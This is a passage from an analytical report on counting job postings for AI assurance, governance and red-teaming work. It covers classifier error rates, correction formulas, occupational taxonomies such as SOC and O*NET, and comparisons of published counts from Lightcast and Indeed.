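The classifier got 99 of the 108 cases right, which matches the 91.7% accuracy CSET reported in April 2026. For AI development jobs alone, its F1 score was 90.5%. The misprint in the table is harmless in itself, but the corrected table shows a false positive rate of 7 in 63, or 11%.

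The 11% false positive rate can't hold for the full data. It would have produced about 54 million false positives, but the classifier flagged only 1.6 million postings in total, so its false positive rate across the whole labour market must be 0.33% or less. The test set was probably much harder than the real data because CSET had deliberately added postings that mention AI or machine learning. A data analyst job that mentions machine learning is easier to misclassify than a nursing job.

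The test is still useful evidence that the classifier can separate building AI from mentioning it, but it doesn't validate the count of 1.6 million. If the false positive rate is 0.01%, about 48,000 of the flagged postings (3%) are wrong, but if it is 0.1%, about 480,000 (30%) are. A test with 63 other jobs, many of them unusually hard to classify, can't distinguish between these two rates. CSET's estimate of 519,000 AI development workers has the same uncertainty because it uses the classified postings.

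Other studies also enrich their samples, because a small random sample would contain hardly any examples of a rare job. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) combined 1,550 random postings with 450 chosen as likely to involve generative AI. This is a sensible way to train a classifier, but estimating how well the classifier performs on the whole market requires a separate random sample.

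Overall accuracy is even less informative than F1. In *Pay and Beyond*, the keyword search for remote work agreed with a language model on 94% of postings, but its F1 was 0.805. If a job makes up 500 of a million postings, a rule that flags nothing is 99.95% accurate.

### Correcting the count of a rare job

If a researcher knows a classifier's recall and false positive rate, the count can be corrected. The share of postings that the classifier flags has two parts:

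flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that recall must be higher than the false positive rate, meaning the classifier does better than guessing.

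Suppose a million postings contain 500 assurance jobs, and a classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It finds 475 of the 500 jobs. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,500 postings, or about 1,000. The raw count is therefore about 1,475, nearly three times the true number, and precision is only 32%. The correction recovers the truth:

(0.1475% − 0.1%) ÷ (95% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.05%, or 500 jobs

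This classifier's raw count is too high when the true share of relevant postings is below about 2%, because false positives outnumber missed jobs, and too low when the share is above that. Assurance work is almost certainly far below 2% of all postings, so a raw count from a similar classifier would be too high.

The correction is only reliable if the false positive rate is very accurate. If the researcher in the example estimated 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the corrected count would be about 710, and with an estimate of 0.12% it would be about 290. To measure the rate to within 0.02 percentage points, the researcher would have to read nearly 100,000 random postings. With CSET's test figures, the formula gives a true share of about minus 13%, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to measure how often reviewers' comments overlap,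 sets negative results to zero. For a job count, it is better to treat a negative result as a sign that the test doesn't fit the data.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the labelled sample contains too many positive examples, as long as the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in the sample as in the full data. Adding assurance jobs to a test set is therefore fine if they are typical, but adding unusually difficult negatives, as CSET seems to have done, breaks the correction.

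It is usually much cheaper to read a random sample of the flagged postings and calculate:

true number = flagged postings × precision ÷ recall

In the example, the formula gives 1,475 × 0.32 ÷ 0.95, or about 500. Reading 400 of the flagged postings would measure precision to within about five percentage points. But the formula also uses recall, which is harder to measure.

### Labelling with language models

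Language models can now label every posting without a specially trained classifier. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes how Upwork, a freelance marketplace, uses one to classify jobs as AI-related or not from their titles, descriptions, requested skills and categories. This should work better than keywords for duties that employers describe indirectly, such as checking a credit model for unfair decisions.

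Language models still make mistakes. Azamnouri and colleagues found that their models sometimes justified a label with phrases that were not in the posting. No single model was best at labeling both collaboration and communication skills, so they used a different model for each. Agreement with the two human readers improved after the models were given stricter instructions, including a list of things not to count. For the machine-learning postings, final agreement was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readers had changed some of their labels after seeing the model's evidence, so part of the improvement may have come from those changes.

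Checking only the postings that a model flags can hide how many it misses. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to find remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. About 95% of the postings it flagged were remote when checked against the text, but it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote in a field on LinkedIn. The model flagged 6.9% of the postings as remote, while employers had marked 13.4%.

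The model tended to find short advertisements that stated remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. It missed 45% of remote jobs in the shortest fifth of advertisements and 63% in the longest fifth. Long advertisements were often for better-paid jobs, so the jobs it missed paid more than the ones it found.

Postings for embedded assurance work have the same pattern, with one relevant duty in a long description of other work. A language model could therefore find nearly all the postings for specialist red teamers but miss many of those for lawyers and risk managers, and checking its precision would not reveal this. The best current models would presumably miss fewer than Farahat's, which had only 7 billion parameters, but a researcher still has to measure how many fewer.

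### When the language changes

Even a classifier with well-measured errors can produce a false trend if employers change how they write advertisements. Suppose the number of assurance jobs in the example stays at 500, but more employers add a sentence about responsible AI to ordinary advertisements. If this raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, the raw count increases from about 1,475 to 1,975, an apparent growth of 34%. CSET similarly warns that a sudden rise in AI skill mentions may reflect short-term enthusiasm.

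Employers may make this worse by writing advertisements with language models. A manager who asks a model for a data analyst advertisement could get a line about ethical AI that has little to do with the job, and leave it in. If thousands of firms use the same few models, the same phrases could spread quickly across unrelated jobs. It is hard to tell how much this has inflated the counts, because employers rarely say whether they used a model.

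Changes in language can also hide growth. Indeed's keyword list included "agentic AI" and "vibe coding", which a list from 2020 would have lacked. New job titles appear too, so a researcher who never updates the list will gradually miss more of the newest work. Updating it only for the latest year would instead make the count jump because of the new keywords. Wiese and colleagues avoided that jump by using the same definitions for every year from 2018 to 2023, but a fixed list misses terms that appear after it is made.

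### A specification for a safety classifier

A classifier should start from the duties described in the posting, as CSET's did. It should mainly check whether the worker will test, evaluate or audit AI systems, research how to make them safe, or set or enforce rules for their use. Mentions of the company's mission, recruitment software or general safety policy should not count as evidence. The labels should separate specialist jobs from embedded ones, and the researcher should publish the rule for borderline cases, such as an information-security engineer at an AI developer.

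Two people should label each test posting independently, without seeing the classifier's answer or the employer's name. A reader who sees "METR" may assume that every job there is assurance work. Azamnouri and colleagues removed company names for a similar reason. Farahat also found inconclusive evidence that a reader who could see the salary judged remote work differently.

The test then needs a random sample of the flagged postings, to measure precision, and a sample of the unflagged ones, to measure recall. Recall is hard to measure for such a rare job. In the example, the classifier missed 25 assurance jobs among nearly a million unflagged postings. If a researcher read 3,000 of these at random and found no assurance jobs, there could still be about 1,000 in the rest, twice the true total. It is more efficient to read more of the postings where missed jobs are likely, such as unflagged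 ones that mention both AI and audit, risk or testing, and to weight each posting read by the number it represents. A smaller random sample should cover everything else. A mistake in that sample can greatly distort the estimate, since a single unflagged posting in Farahat's audit could represent 300 others.

A researcher can also take known assurance jobs from employers' career pages or the 80,000 Hours board, find them in the database and count how many the classifier flags. This directly estimates recall for specialist jobs, but probably overstates it for embedded ones.

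To measure growth, the researcher should run two versions of the classifier on every year of data: one frozen at the start of the study and one with updated keywords and examples. Suppose the frozen version finds 400 jobs in 2024 and 500 in 2026, while the updated version finds 420 and 700. Measured growth is then 25% with the frozen version and 67% with the updated one. The researcher should read the roughly 200 extra postings from 2026 to find out whether they are real assurance jobs or ordinary jobs described in fashionable terms. Both versions need a new audit each year, because their error rates can change even if the software doesn't.

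## Fitting the jobs to occupational and task taxonomies

Governments publish employment and pay figures by occupation, so researchers who want to compare assurance postings with those figures have to match each posting to a taxonomy, a standard list of occupations, tasks or skills. The official US and international lists have no separate occupation for AI auditors, evaluators, red teamers or ethicists, so these jobs are counted in much larger groups. One alternative is to count the duties in each posting instead of whole jobs.

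### How the official lists work

US federal agencies classify workers with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). It divides all paid work into 867 detailed occupations, which combine into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. An occupation covers many jobs with similar tasks. A "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", for example, counts as a registered nurse.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024) contains the coding rules. Coders classify people by the work they perform. If a job fits two occupations, they choose the one that requires more skill or, if the skill is equal, the one that takes more of the worker's time. People who mainly plan and direct resources go into the management group. Work that no detailed occupation describes goes into a residual occupation whose title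 ends in "All Other".

The SOC gives each job a single code, so it can't record embedded roles. A company lawyer who spends a tenth of the week approving new uses of AI is counted as a lawyer, and would still be counted as one if the government created a code for AI governance officers.

The US Labor Department's Occupational Information Network, O\*NET, splits some SOC occupations into narrower ones, for a total of 1,016, and provides data on 923 of them. The data include skills, task statements and more than 56,000 job titles. Workers and experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency.

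The International Labour Organization maintains the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which other countries use directly or adapt. Like the SOC, the current version, from 2008, has four levels. It groups jobs by the level and type of skill they require. The European Commission's ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations) attaches narrower occupations to the ISCO groups and links each one to a list of skills, much as O\*NET does for the SOC.

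### No code for AI assurance

O\*NET updates its content often but rarely changes its list of occupations. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists four versions of the database released between December 2025 and August 2026. In February, O\*NET used employers' postings to update the job titles for 635 occupations. A title such as "AI red teamer" could therefore enter the database quickly, but only as another name for an existing occupation.

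O\*NET's list of occupations is still the 2019 edition. O\*NET's *Additional Initiatives* counts only four new and emerging occupations in it, all in cybersecurity. In 2009, O\*NET added 153.

The 2008 edition of ISCO predates these jobs too. The evidence on ESCO is older and weaker. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, searched ESCO for terms such as "ethics", "machine learning" and "security". They found ethical hackers, data protection officers and corporate social responsibility managers, but concluded that both ESCO and O\*NET represented AI ethics jobs poorly. The Commission has revised ESCO since then, so their search doesn't rule out newer entries.

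In the United States, the next chance for a new code is the SOC revision planned for 2028. The government invited proposals in June 2024, singling out only care workers as a possible new occupation, and closed the comment period that August. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* still gives no date for the second notice, which will contain the committee's recommendations. The final list is due in 2027, so little time remains for a second round of comments.

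AI assurance may not get its own code even when the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is next revised. The SOC can add a detailed occupation only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect and publish data on it, which is hard for a small group of workers scattered across many employers. The revision committee also has to keep the statistics as comparable over time as possible. If it leaves assurance out, the next review will come ten years later. Even if it adds a code, researchers may have to wait for task data, since O\*NET moved to the 2018 SOC only in November 2020.

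Other governments update their lists more often. China recognised 11 new occupations and 23 new specialties in September 2026, including technicians for robots with embodied AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). Frequent additions let statistics cover new work sooner, but they make it harder to compare one year with the next. In *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), the US Department of Labor asked the public for ideas and named O\*NET's timeliness and level of detail among the things to improve.

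### Coding three real advertisements

O\*NET's instructions for coding a job are to search for likely occupations, then compare the job with the description and tasks of each one. The table applies this method and the SOC rules to three of the advertisements described earlier.

| Advertisement | Nearest code | Occupation in the official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| METR, evaluation engineer | Software Developers (15-1252) | Software Developers |
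| Macquarie, AI governance manager | Compliance Officers (13-1041) | Compliance Officers |
| OpenAI, cyber red teamer | Penetration Testers (15-1299.04) | Computer Occupations, All Other (15-1299) |

Two careful coders could put identical evaluation jobs in different occupations. METR wants a strong software engineer above all, so the closest match for its job is Software Developers, an occupation of more than a million people. But another coder could decide that measuring what AI models can do is research. Under the rule about skill, that coder would put the job in Computer and Information Research Scientists, an occupation of only about 35,000.

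The word "manager" in Macquarie's advertisement is misleading. The person mostly coordinates and advises rather than directing resources, so the SOC's management group is a poor fit, though software that codes by title might put the job there anyway. Compliance Officers is closer, although that occupation is broad enough to include coroners. The SOC is a US system and the job is in Sydney, so this coding shows how the same job would be classified if it were in New York.

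OpenAI's red teamer has the best match, O\*NET's *Penetration Testers*. That occupation's 22 tasks include testing systems by trying to gain access to them and simulating the techniques of known attackers, but they concern networks, devices and applications. None involves checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, or judging whether its answers give an attacker anything new. My Next Move's *Data sources for Penetration Testers* dates the task statements in O\*NET's May 2026 release to 2020, before ChatGPT's release.

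Employment statistics don't separate penetration testers from the rest of Computer Occupations, All Other. O\*NET's *Computer Occupations, All Other* gives a total of 472,000 employees in 2024. If the United States had 1,000 AI red teamers and their number doubled, the total would rise by about 0.2%, too little to notice. The group's median pay is also a poor guide to red teamers' pay. It was $116,580 in 2025, while OpenAI offers its red teamer at least $198,000.

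The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) has the same problem. The *Penetration Testers* page on the careers website CareerFitter gives the ISCO code as 2529, which covers database and network professionals "not elsewhere classified".

Other red teamers would fall under still more codes. OpenAI's biosafety specialist would probably go into a life-science occupation, and July AI's storytellers might count as writers. So no existing code could serve as a proxy for red teaming, and adding up all the candidate codes would count hundreds of thousands of people who do no red teaming.

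### Lists that change faster

Companies that sell job-posting data keep their own taxonomies. Lightcast's *List of changes in LOT v7* shows that the latest version of its occupation list adds Artificial Intelligence Engineer, with specialisms in deep learning, generative AI, machine learning and language processing. It also adds Risk Manager and Operational Risk Analyst, but nothing specific to AI audit, governance or red teaming. A commercial taxonomy can therefore include AI development jobs years before a government one does and still lack a category for AI assurance work.

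Skill lists can have more specific categories. Magrini (2026), in *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, used more than 400 AI skills that Lightcast sorts into ten clusters, including AI ethics. She reported that demand for "trustworthiness" in AI jobs rose by more than 6,000% from January 2022 to April 2026. She gave no starting number, so this could still mean few AI assurance jobs. A rise from 10 postings to 610 would be a 6,000% increase.

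The meaning of "trustworthiness" in job postings may also have changed. In 2022, AI jobs that asked for it advertised a median salary of $84,400, below the average for AI jobs. By 2025, the median was $181,100, above average. Magrini reads this as a premium for the skill. But employers may once have used the word mostly for honest employees and now use it more for reliable AI systems, which would bring different, better-paid jobs into the count. Someone would have to read a sample of the postings to find out.

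The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, a public framework that falls between an occupation list and a skill list. It describes work roles through statements of tasks, knowledge and skills, which NIST updates independently of the SOC. In 2024, NIST included AI security as a competency area, meaning a body of knowledge and skill that people in various roles may need. A competency area suits embedded work better than a separate occupation would. But the framework covers security, so it is a poor guide to jobs like Macquarie's, which mostly involve internal approvals and documentation.

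Professional bodies also have competence frameworks. IAPP maintains a body of knowledge for its AI governance certificate, and ISACA, an association for IT auditors, maintains one for its AI audit certificate. These lists are closer to assurance work than any official taxonomy, and they can change whenever the association revises its exam. However, they describe what a candidate should know, and employers may not ask for much of it.

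The taxonomies differ greatly in how often they change:

| Taxonomy | Who updates it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | Office of Management and Budget | 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018; next in 2028 |
| O\*NET | US Labor Department | Content several times a year; occupation list mainly after SOC revisions |
| ISCO | International Labour Organization | Current version from 2008, previous one from 1988 |
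| ESCO | European Commission | New versions every few years |
| NICE | NIST | Numbered versions, with no fixed ten-year cycle |
| Vendor lists | Lightcast and its competitors | When the company chooses |
| Certificate frameworks | IAPP, ISACA and others | When the association revises its exam |

A researcher who wants both stability and detail can give every posting a SOC code, which allows comparison with official employment statistics, and a code from a newer list, which distinguishes assurance jobs from others. Lightcast's US data won't provide that detail, because its tools also use the 2019 version of O\*NET.

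### An early list built from postings

Rismani and Moon made an early attempt to build a list for this field from job advertisements. Every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, they searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired for phrases such as "AI ethicist" and "Responsible AI lead". They found few relevant postings this way, so they added others from mailing lists and the 80,000 Hours job board. Of the 94 postings they collected, they kept the 79 that were in industry, including nonprofits, and involved putting AI ethics into practice.

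The lead researcher labelled the responsibilities, qualifications, skills and attitudes in each posting, and a student checked the method on a tenth of them. The researchers also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. From these sources, they described seven roles:

| Role | Postings | Main work | Typical skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Research on fairness, safety, alignment and similar problems | Programming, analysis, leading research |
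| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Impact assessments and policy research | Research methods, data analysis, working with stakeholders |
| Data scientist | 10 | Testing models for fairness and transparency | Statistics, programming, knowledge of AI auditing |
| Engineer | 8 | Building tools to test and monitor models | Software and machine-learning development |
| Manager | 7 | Bringing responsible AI into products or running programmes | Business judgement, setting priorities |
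| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpreting and applying policy | Knowledge of law and AI technology |
| Director | 4 | Setting company-wide strategy | Leadership, technical and policy knowledge |

The seven roles account for only 71 of the 79 postings. Rismani and Moon also mention several emerging job types, which may explain the other eight. Red teamers and auditors have no row of their own, and METR's evaluation engineer would fall between the data scientist and the engineer.

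Postings for managers mostly asked for a technical degree, but most of the five managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had degrees in fields such as philosophy, media studies and policy, and had taught themselves about AI ethics. Five interviews are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to treat the qualifications in postings as a strict limit on who could fill the jobs.

The list is a useful description of what employers wanted at the time, but it can't show how common each role was, because the search terms determined much of what the researchers found. All the postings were in English, came from companies in North America and Europe, and predate ChatGPT. Later studies have mostly used larger samples. Wiese and colleagues, for example, searched Lightcast's data for keywords instead of reading each posting. These studies are better for measuring trends, but they haven't produced an agreed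 list of assurance jobs to replace Rismani and Moon's.

### Counting duties instead of jobs

A task-based count avoids having to put each job in one category. The researcher first writes a fixed list of assurance tasks, such as:

- design a capability test
- try to get past a model's safeguards
- check conformity with a standard
- assess the risks of a proposed use of AI
- report findings to a developer or regulator.

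The researcher then splits each posting into its duties, matches them to the list and calculates:

assurance share of a posting = matching duties ÷ all duties

Adding up each posting's share of assurance duties gives the amount of assurance work, measured in full jobs. Suppose employers advertise for five red teamers, whose duties are all assurance work, and 100 company lawyers, each with ten duties, one of which is to approve new uses of AI. Counting only specialists gives 5 jobs, and counting every posting that includes some assurance gives 105. Adding up the shares gives 5 + (100 × 0.1), or 15.

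The method's main advantage is that it includes embedded roles, such as the many privacy jobs that now involve AI, without counting each one as a full assurance job. It also makes the field's vague boundary easier to handle, because readers who think a task doesn't belong can remove it and recalculate the total.

The biggest weakness is that advertisements list duties but not the hours spent on each. Approving new uses of AI might take 2% of a lawyer's week or 40%, so the total in the example could be anywhere from 7 to 45 jobs. The measured share also depends on how finely employers divide the work. If testing AI is one of four duties, it makes up 25% of the posting. If the employer lists designing tests, running them, analysing the results and writing them up as separate duties, the same work makes up four duties out of seven, or 57%.

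O\*NET's importance scores don't measure how long tasks take. For penetration testers, documenting what they find scores highest at 96, compared with 94 for finding the weaknesses. A count of tasks doesn't measure time either, and it can be badly wrong if the tasks are misclassified. CareerFitter's page on the same occupation classes 21 of the 22 tasks as mainly records or administration and concludes that about 95% of the job is replaceable, although several of those tasks involve designing or carrying out attacks.

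A better approach would be to ask a sample of people in each type of job how they spend their time, then weight each duty in the postings by the average hours spent on it. Until someone does this, researchers should publish a low and a high estimate alongside the one that weights all duties equally.

It is also unclear how well a task list built from real work fits job postings. In October 2026, researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab tested this with TaskNet, a task list for six occupations that they built from interviews with 132 workers. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports that the researchers found 79 tasks with no equivalent in O\*NET. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks that other workers reported, compared with 79% for O\*NET. For activities in job postings, TaskNet covered 72.5% and O\*NET covered 70.2%.

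The interviews brought the list much closer to what workers said they did, but barely closer to what employers advertised. Each list missed more than a quarter of the advertised activities. The six occupations weren't assurance jobs, and newer work could match even less well. Matching also produces false positives. One of O\*NET's tasks for penetration testers is to audit networks "using established criteria", which resembles checking conformity with a standard but needn't involve AI. Each task on an assurance list should therefore explicitly involve examining an AI system.

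These gaps can also affect research outside assurance. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of how AI affects work and found that most such research relies heavily on O\*NET. If a task is missing from the database, many of those studies will miss it too.

O\*NET can add tasks without adding occupations. Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System*, describe how it collects suggestions from workers and experts. It can also search for new tasks by technology. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that, for a single release, O\*NET used AI and expert review to identify new tasks related to drones in 55 occupations. O\*NET could do the same for tasks in testing and governing AI, covering lawyers, risk managers and software developers at once,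 without waiting for the 2028 SOC.

Even a good task list will go out of date, because AI is changing the tasks. The TaskNet researchers' collaborators at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI work, attributed five new or altered tasks to AI, including evaluating AI systems in software engineering and reviewing legal material that AI had written. Assurance tasks are changing too. METR's engineer reads transcripts for bugs, but if a model takes over the first reading, the engineer may spend that time checking the model's conclusions instead. A fixed list would show one assurance task disappearing and might have no entry for its replacement, even though the engineer still spends the whole week on assurance. Running a frozen list alongside an updated one would help, as it does with a classifier, but researchers would also need to remeasure the hours spent on each task.

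## What the published counts show

Researchers have twice counted US job postings for AI ethics and governance work in Lightcast's database, finding about 107,000 a year in one count and about 1,000 a year in the other.

### Two counts from one database

Wiese and colleagues produced the larger count. Their AI keywords matched 4,457,851 US postings from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 388,107 also matched an ethics keyword, 367,439 matched a governance keyword, and 114,913 matched both, so 640,633 postings matched at least one, or about 107,000 a year. This is consistent with the researchers' statement that employers now request more than 100,000 such professionals annually, although the yearly figure is a six-year average and counts postings rather than people.

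They also report that the share of AI postings with "ethics and governance skills" rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% five years later. These figures must describe each skill set separately, although the wording suggests one combined group. Over the six years, the ethics set makes up 8.7% of AI postings, the governance set 8.2% and the two combined 14.4%, and yearly shares that rise from 6% to 10% can't average 14.4%.

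The numbers are so high because of the keywords used to identify postings. The researchers asked GPT-4 for suggestions, added terms from earlier studies and had experts review the result. The ethics terms include "fairness", "bias" and "privacy", and the governance terms include "compliance", "risk management" and "stakeholder engagement". The method doesn't require these words to refer to AI. A bank's posting for a data scientist who knows machine learning and privacy law can qualify whether the recruit will audit models or just has to handle customer records lawfully. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully separate core ethics and governance professionals from people who do such work as a side duty.

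To find the skills that distinguish these jobs, they used a location quotient, a ratio that usually shows how concentrated an industry is in one region compared with a larger area. Here it compares two sets of postings:

location quotient = share of AI ethics postings that ask for a skill ÷ share of all postings that ask for it

If 4% of AI ethics postings and 1% of all postings list a skill, dividing the first share by the second gives a quotient of 4. Any skill with a quotient above 1 counts as a core competency. By this measure, ethics postings emphasise technology, research, policy and regulation, while governance postings place more emphasis on project management and less on science.

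The quotient makes some skills look more distinctive than they are. One high-scoring group, which covers ethics, regulation and legal compliance, includes data ethics and knowledge of privacy laws. If those skills were also among the unpublished keywords used to select the postings, a high score was guaranteed. Comparing AI ethics jobs with all jobs also inflates the score of any skill common in AI work. Suppose 2% of all postings list Python, compared with 40% of both AI postings and AI ethics postings. The quotient is 20, even though Python is no more common in AI ethics postings than in other AI postings. Comparing AI ethics postings with AI postings instead would give a quotient of 1.

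The smaller count comes from Lightcast. Bittle (2023), in *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings*, found that about 530 of 113,568 US AI postings (0.47%) from roughly the first half of 2023 mentioned ethical AI, four times the share in 2019. To count, a posting had to mention "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". The words presumably had to be close together, because "responsible for" appears in a large share of all job advertisements and would otherwise have produced a much higher figure.

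A search for these phrases misses postings that ask for AI governance, red teaming or bias testing without using any of the four words. The top employer was Humana, a health insurer, followed by technology and professional services firms. Bittle notes that firms such as PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deloitte often hire early for new skills because they sell advice on them. Some of the 530 jobs therefore probably involved advising clients rather than checking the firm's own systems.

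Doubling Bittle's count to cover a full year gives about 1,070 postings, a hundredth of the larger figure. The gap has two parts, because the studies disagree both about which jobs are AI jobs and about which of those qualify. Changing one definition at a time separates them:

| AI postings from | Ethics or governance terms from | AI postings a year | Share that qualify | Qualifying postings a year |
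|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiese and colleagues | Wiese and colleagues | 743,000 | 14.4% | 107,000 |
| Wiese and colleagues | Bittle | 743,000 | 0.47% | 3,500 |
| Bittle | Bittle | 227,000 | 0.47% | 1,070 |

The choice of terms accounts for a factor of about 31 and the choice of AI postings for a factor of about 3.3, which multiply to give the full hundredfold gap. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of terms accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

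The split is approximate because the middle row assumes that Bittle's phrases would be equally common in the larger set of AI postings, and because it compares a six-year average with half of 2023. The terms would probably account for even more of the gap in a comparison for 2023 alone, because Wiese and colleagues found fewer AI postings that year and a higher share of them with ethics and governance skills.

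### The 2023 dip

AI postings in the larger study nearly doubled from 2018 to 2022, then fell almost to their 2018 level in 2023. Wiese and colleagues suggest that mass layoffs at technology companies may have caused the drop. They cite the 2024 edition of Stanford's annual AI Index, which found that every group of AI skills except generative AI lost market share in 2023. This means employers cut back on AI hiring more than on other hiring, so a general slowdown in hiring doesn't fully explain the drop.

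The dip ended in 2024, when most groups of AI skills gained share again and generative AI rose from 0.05% to 0.22% of postings, according to Lightcast's *Quantifying AI*. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that 2.5% of US postings mentioned AI skills in 2025, a share 55% higher than in 2024 and 72% higher than in 2022. Those increases imply shares of about 1.6% in 2024 and 1.45% in 2022, so the share had passed its earlier peak by 2024.

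The dip makes any growth rate that ends in 2023 hard to interpret. The number of AI postings was almost the same in 2018 and 2023, so a rise from 6% to 10% in the share that ask for ethics skills means about two thirds more such postings, or growth of 11% a year. The rate from 2018 to 2022 would be higher, because even if the share had stayed at 6%, the number of these postings would have nearly doubled, growing about 19% a year.

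Ethics and governance postings fell less than other AI postings in 2023. Employers may have protected this work while cutting other AI jobs, or technology companies may have cut AI hiring while banks, whose postings tend to mention compliance anyway, kept recruiting. Finance and insurance had the highest share of ethics and governance postings of any industry in the study. Changes within each industry would help to separate these explanations. Within industries, the share of all postings with these skills seemed to level off in 2023 after rising steadily since 2018.

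### Indeed's count and the effect of regulation

In June 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab published a count of job postings containing phrases such as "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". On average across 22 countries, 0.9% of AI postings contained one of these phrases in the year to March 2025, compared with almost none in 2019. The share was 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in Britain and 1% in the United States, while Japan, Mexico and Brazil were below average.

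The American figure is about twice Bittle's, but it comes from a different set of postings, nearly two years later, and uses a list that includes "AI governance" and "AI safety". We can't tell how much of the difference is growth.

Among US job postings that mention AI, Indeed found responsible AI in 3.5% of those for legal jobs, 2.3% of those in both banking and finance and research and development, and 1.7% of those in education. The shares were lower for technology jobs. Wiese and colleagues found AI ethics skills most often in postings for computer and information research scientists, at nearly 5% in 2023. They divided by all the postings for an occupation, not just those that mention AI, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

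Fields can rank differently by the share of AI postings that mention responsible AI than by the number that do. Suppose law and software each have 10,000 postings. If 5% of the legal postings mention AI, and 3.5% of those mention responsible AI, that makes about 18 responsible AI postings. If 40% of the software postings mention AI, and 1% of those mention responsible AI, that makes 40. Law has the higher share, which is Indeed's measure, but software has more responsible AI postings. Someone choosing a career in law could reasonably look at the share, but a training programme deciding how many places to offer needs the number of postings.

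Indeed Hiring Lab also used indicators from Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool to test whether countries with stronger AI regulation had more responsible AI postings. It found no significant relationship with either the number of AI laws passed or the amount of legislative discussion. The lab suggests that companies may be protecting their reputations rather than responding to regulation, and that multinationals may reuse the same advertisement in several countries whatever the local rules.

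The test is weak evidence against an effect of regulation. With only 22 countries, a correlation has to be above about 0.42 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the lab could easily have missed a moderate effect. The indicators also seem to measure only national legislation, since the lab describes the Netherlands and Sweden as having limited regulation even though the EU's AI Act covers both. Most of the Act's duties did not yet apply in March 2025, so employers may not have started recruiting for them.

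The pattern across occupations is at least as consistent with regulation as with reputation. Law and finance already have professional and legal rules that apply when a firm uses AI, for example in credit decisions. A country's general AI laws would not capture those rules. If companies were mainly advertising their values, the language should be spread more evenly across their AI jobs, including technical ones.

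The phrases spread at a similar pace in most countries, as they would if multinationals copied their advertisements, and this gives some support to the reputational explanation. The recruitment site Onrec, reporting on the study, says that firms often put the commitments in advertisements for "client-facing or governance-heavy roles". The client-facing jobs fit the reputational explanation, though regulation could explain the governance jobs. Indeed's researchers found similar patterns in job titles, which are much less likely than descriptions to contain a company slogan.

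Language could explain some of the differences between countries. The lab searched for English phrases in every country, along with phrases in local languages. Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Belgium had the highest shares, and all four have many international employers that recruit in English. "Responsible AI" is a fixed expression in English, while Japanese or Portuguese advertisements might describe the same duty in several ways.

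A better test would remove company boilerplate from the postings and follow the same employers across countries, before and after a particular legal duty took effect. If reputation is the main cause, most of the mentions should disappear with the boilerplate. If regulation is the main cause, job duties should change first in the countries where the law applies. Without such a test, reputation is a plausible guess about why the phrases spread, and sector rules probably better explain where they are most common.

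### A growing number of AI postings

Indeed's responsible AI series, the source of the 0.9% share of AI postings, ends in March 2025, and the number of AI postings has grown quickly since. A separate Indeed Hiring Lab update reports that a record 4.2% of US postings mentioned AI in December 2025. The share was nearly 45% in data and analytics, about 15% in marketing and 9% in human resources.

When AI postings grow quickly, responsible AI postings can increase substantially even if their share stays the same. If AI postings rise 55% in a year and responsible AI stays at 1% of them, responsible AI postings also rise 55%.

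The definition of an AI posting is changing too. Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year, and the list covers AI ethics and governance, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the AI Index series. The 2026 edition added 24 skills and a new group for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

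A posting counts toward the AI total if it asks for at least one skill on the list, so a posting for a company lawyer that asks only for AI ethics is included. This raises the ethics share slightly, because the posting enters both the numerator and the denominator. Adding agentic AI to the list lowers the share, because most postings for people who build agents don't mention ethics. Comparing the 2023 share from one edition of the AI Index with the 2025 share from another would therefore mix changes in hiring with changes in the skill list.

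### The 80,000 Hours board

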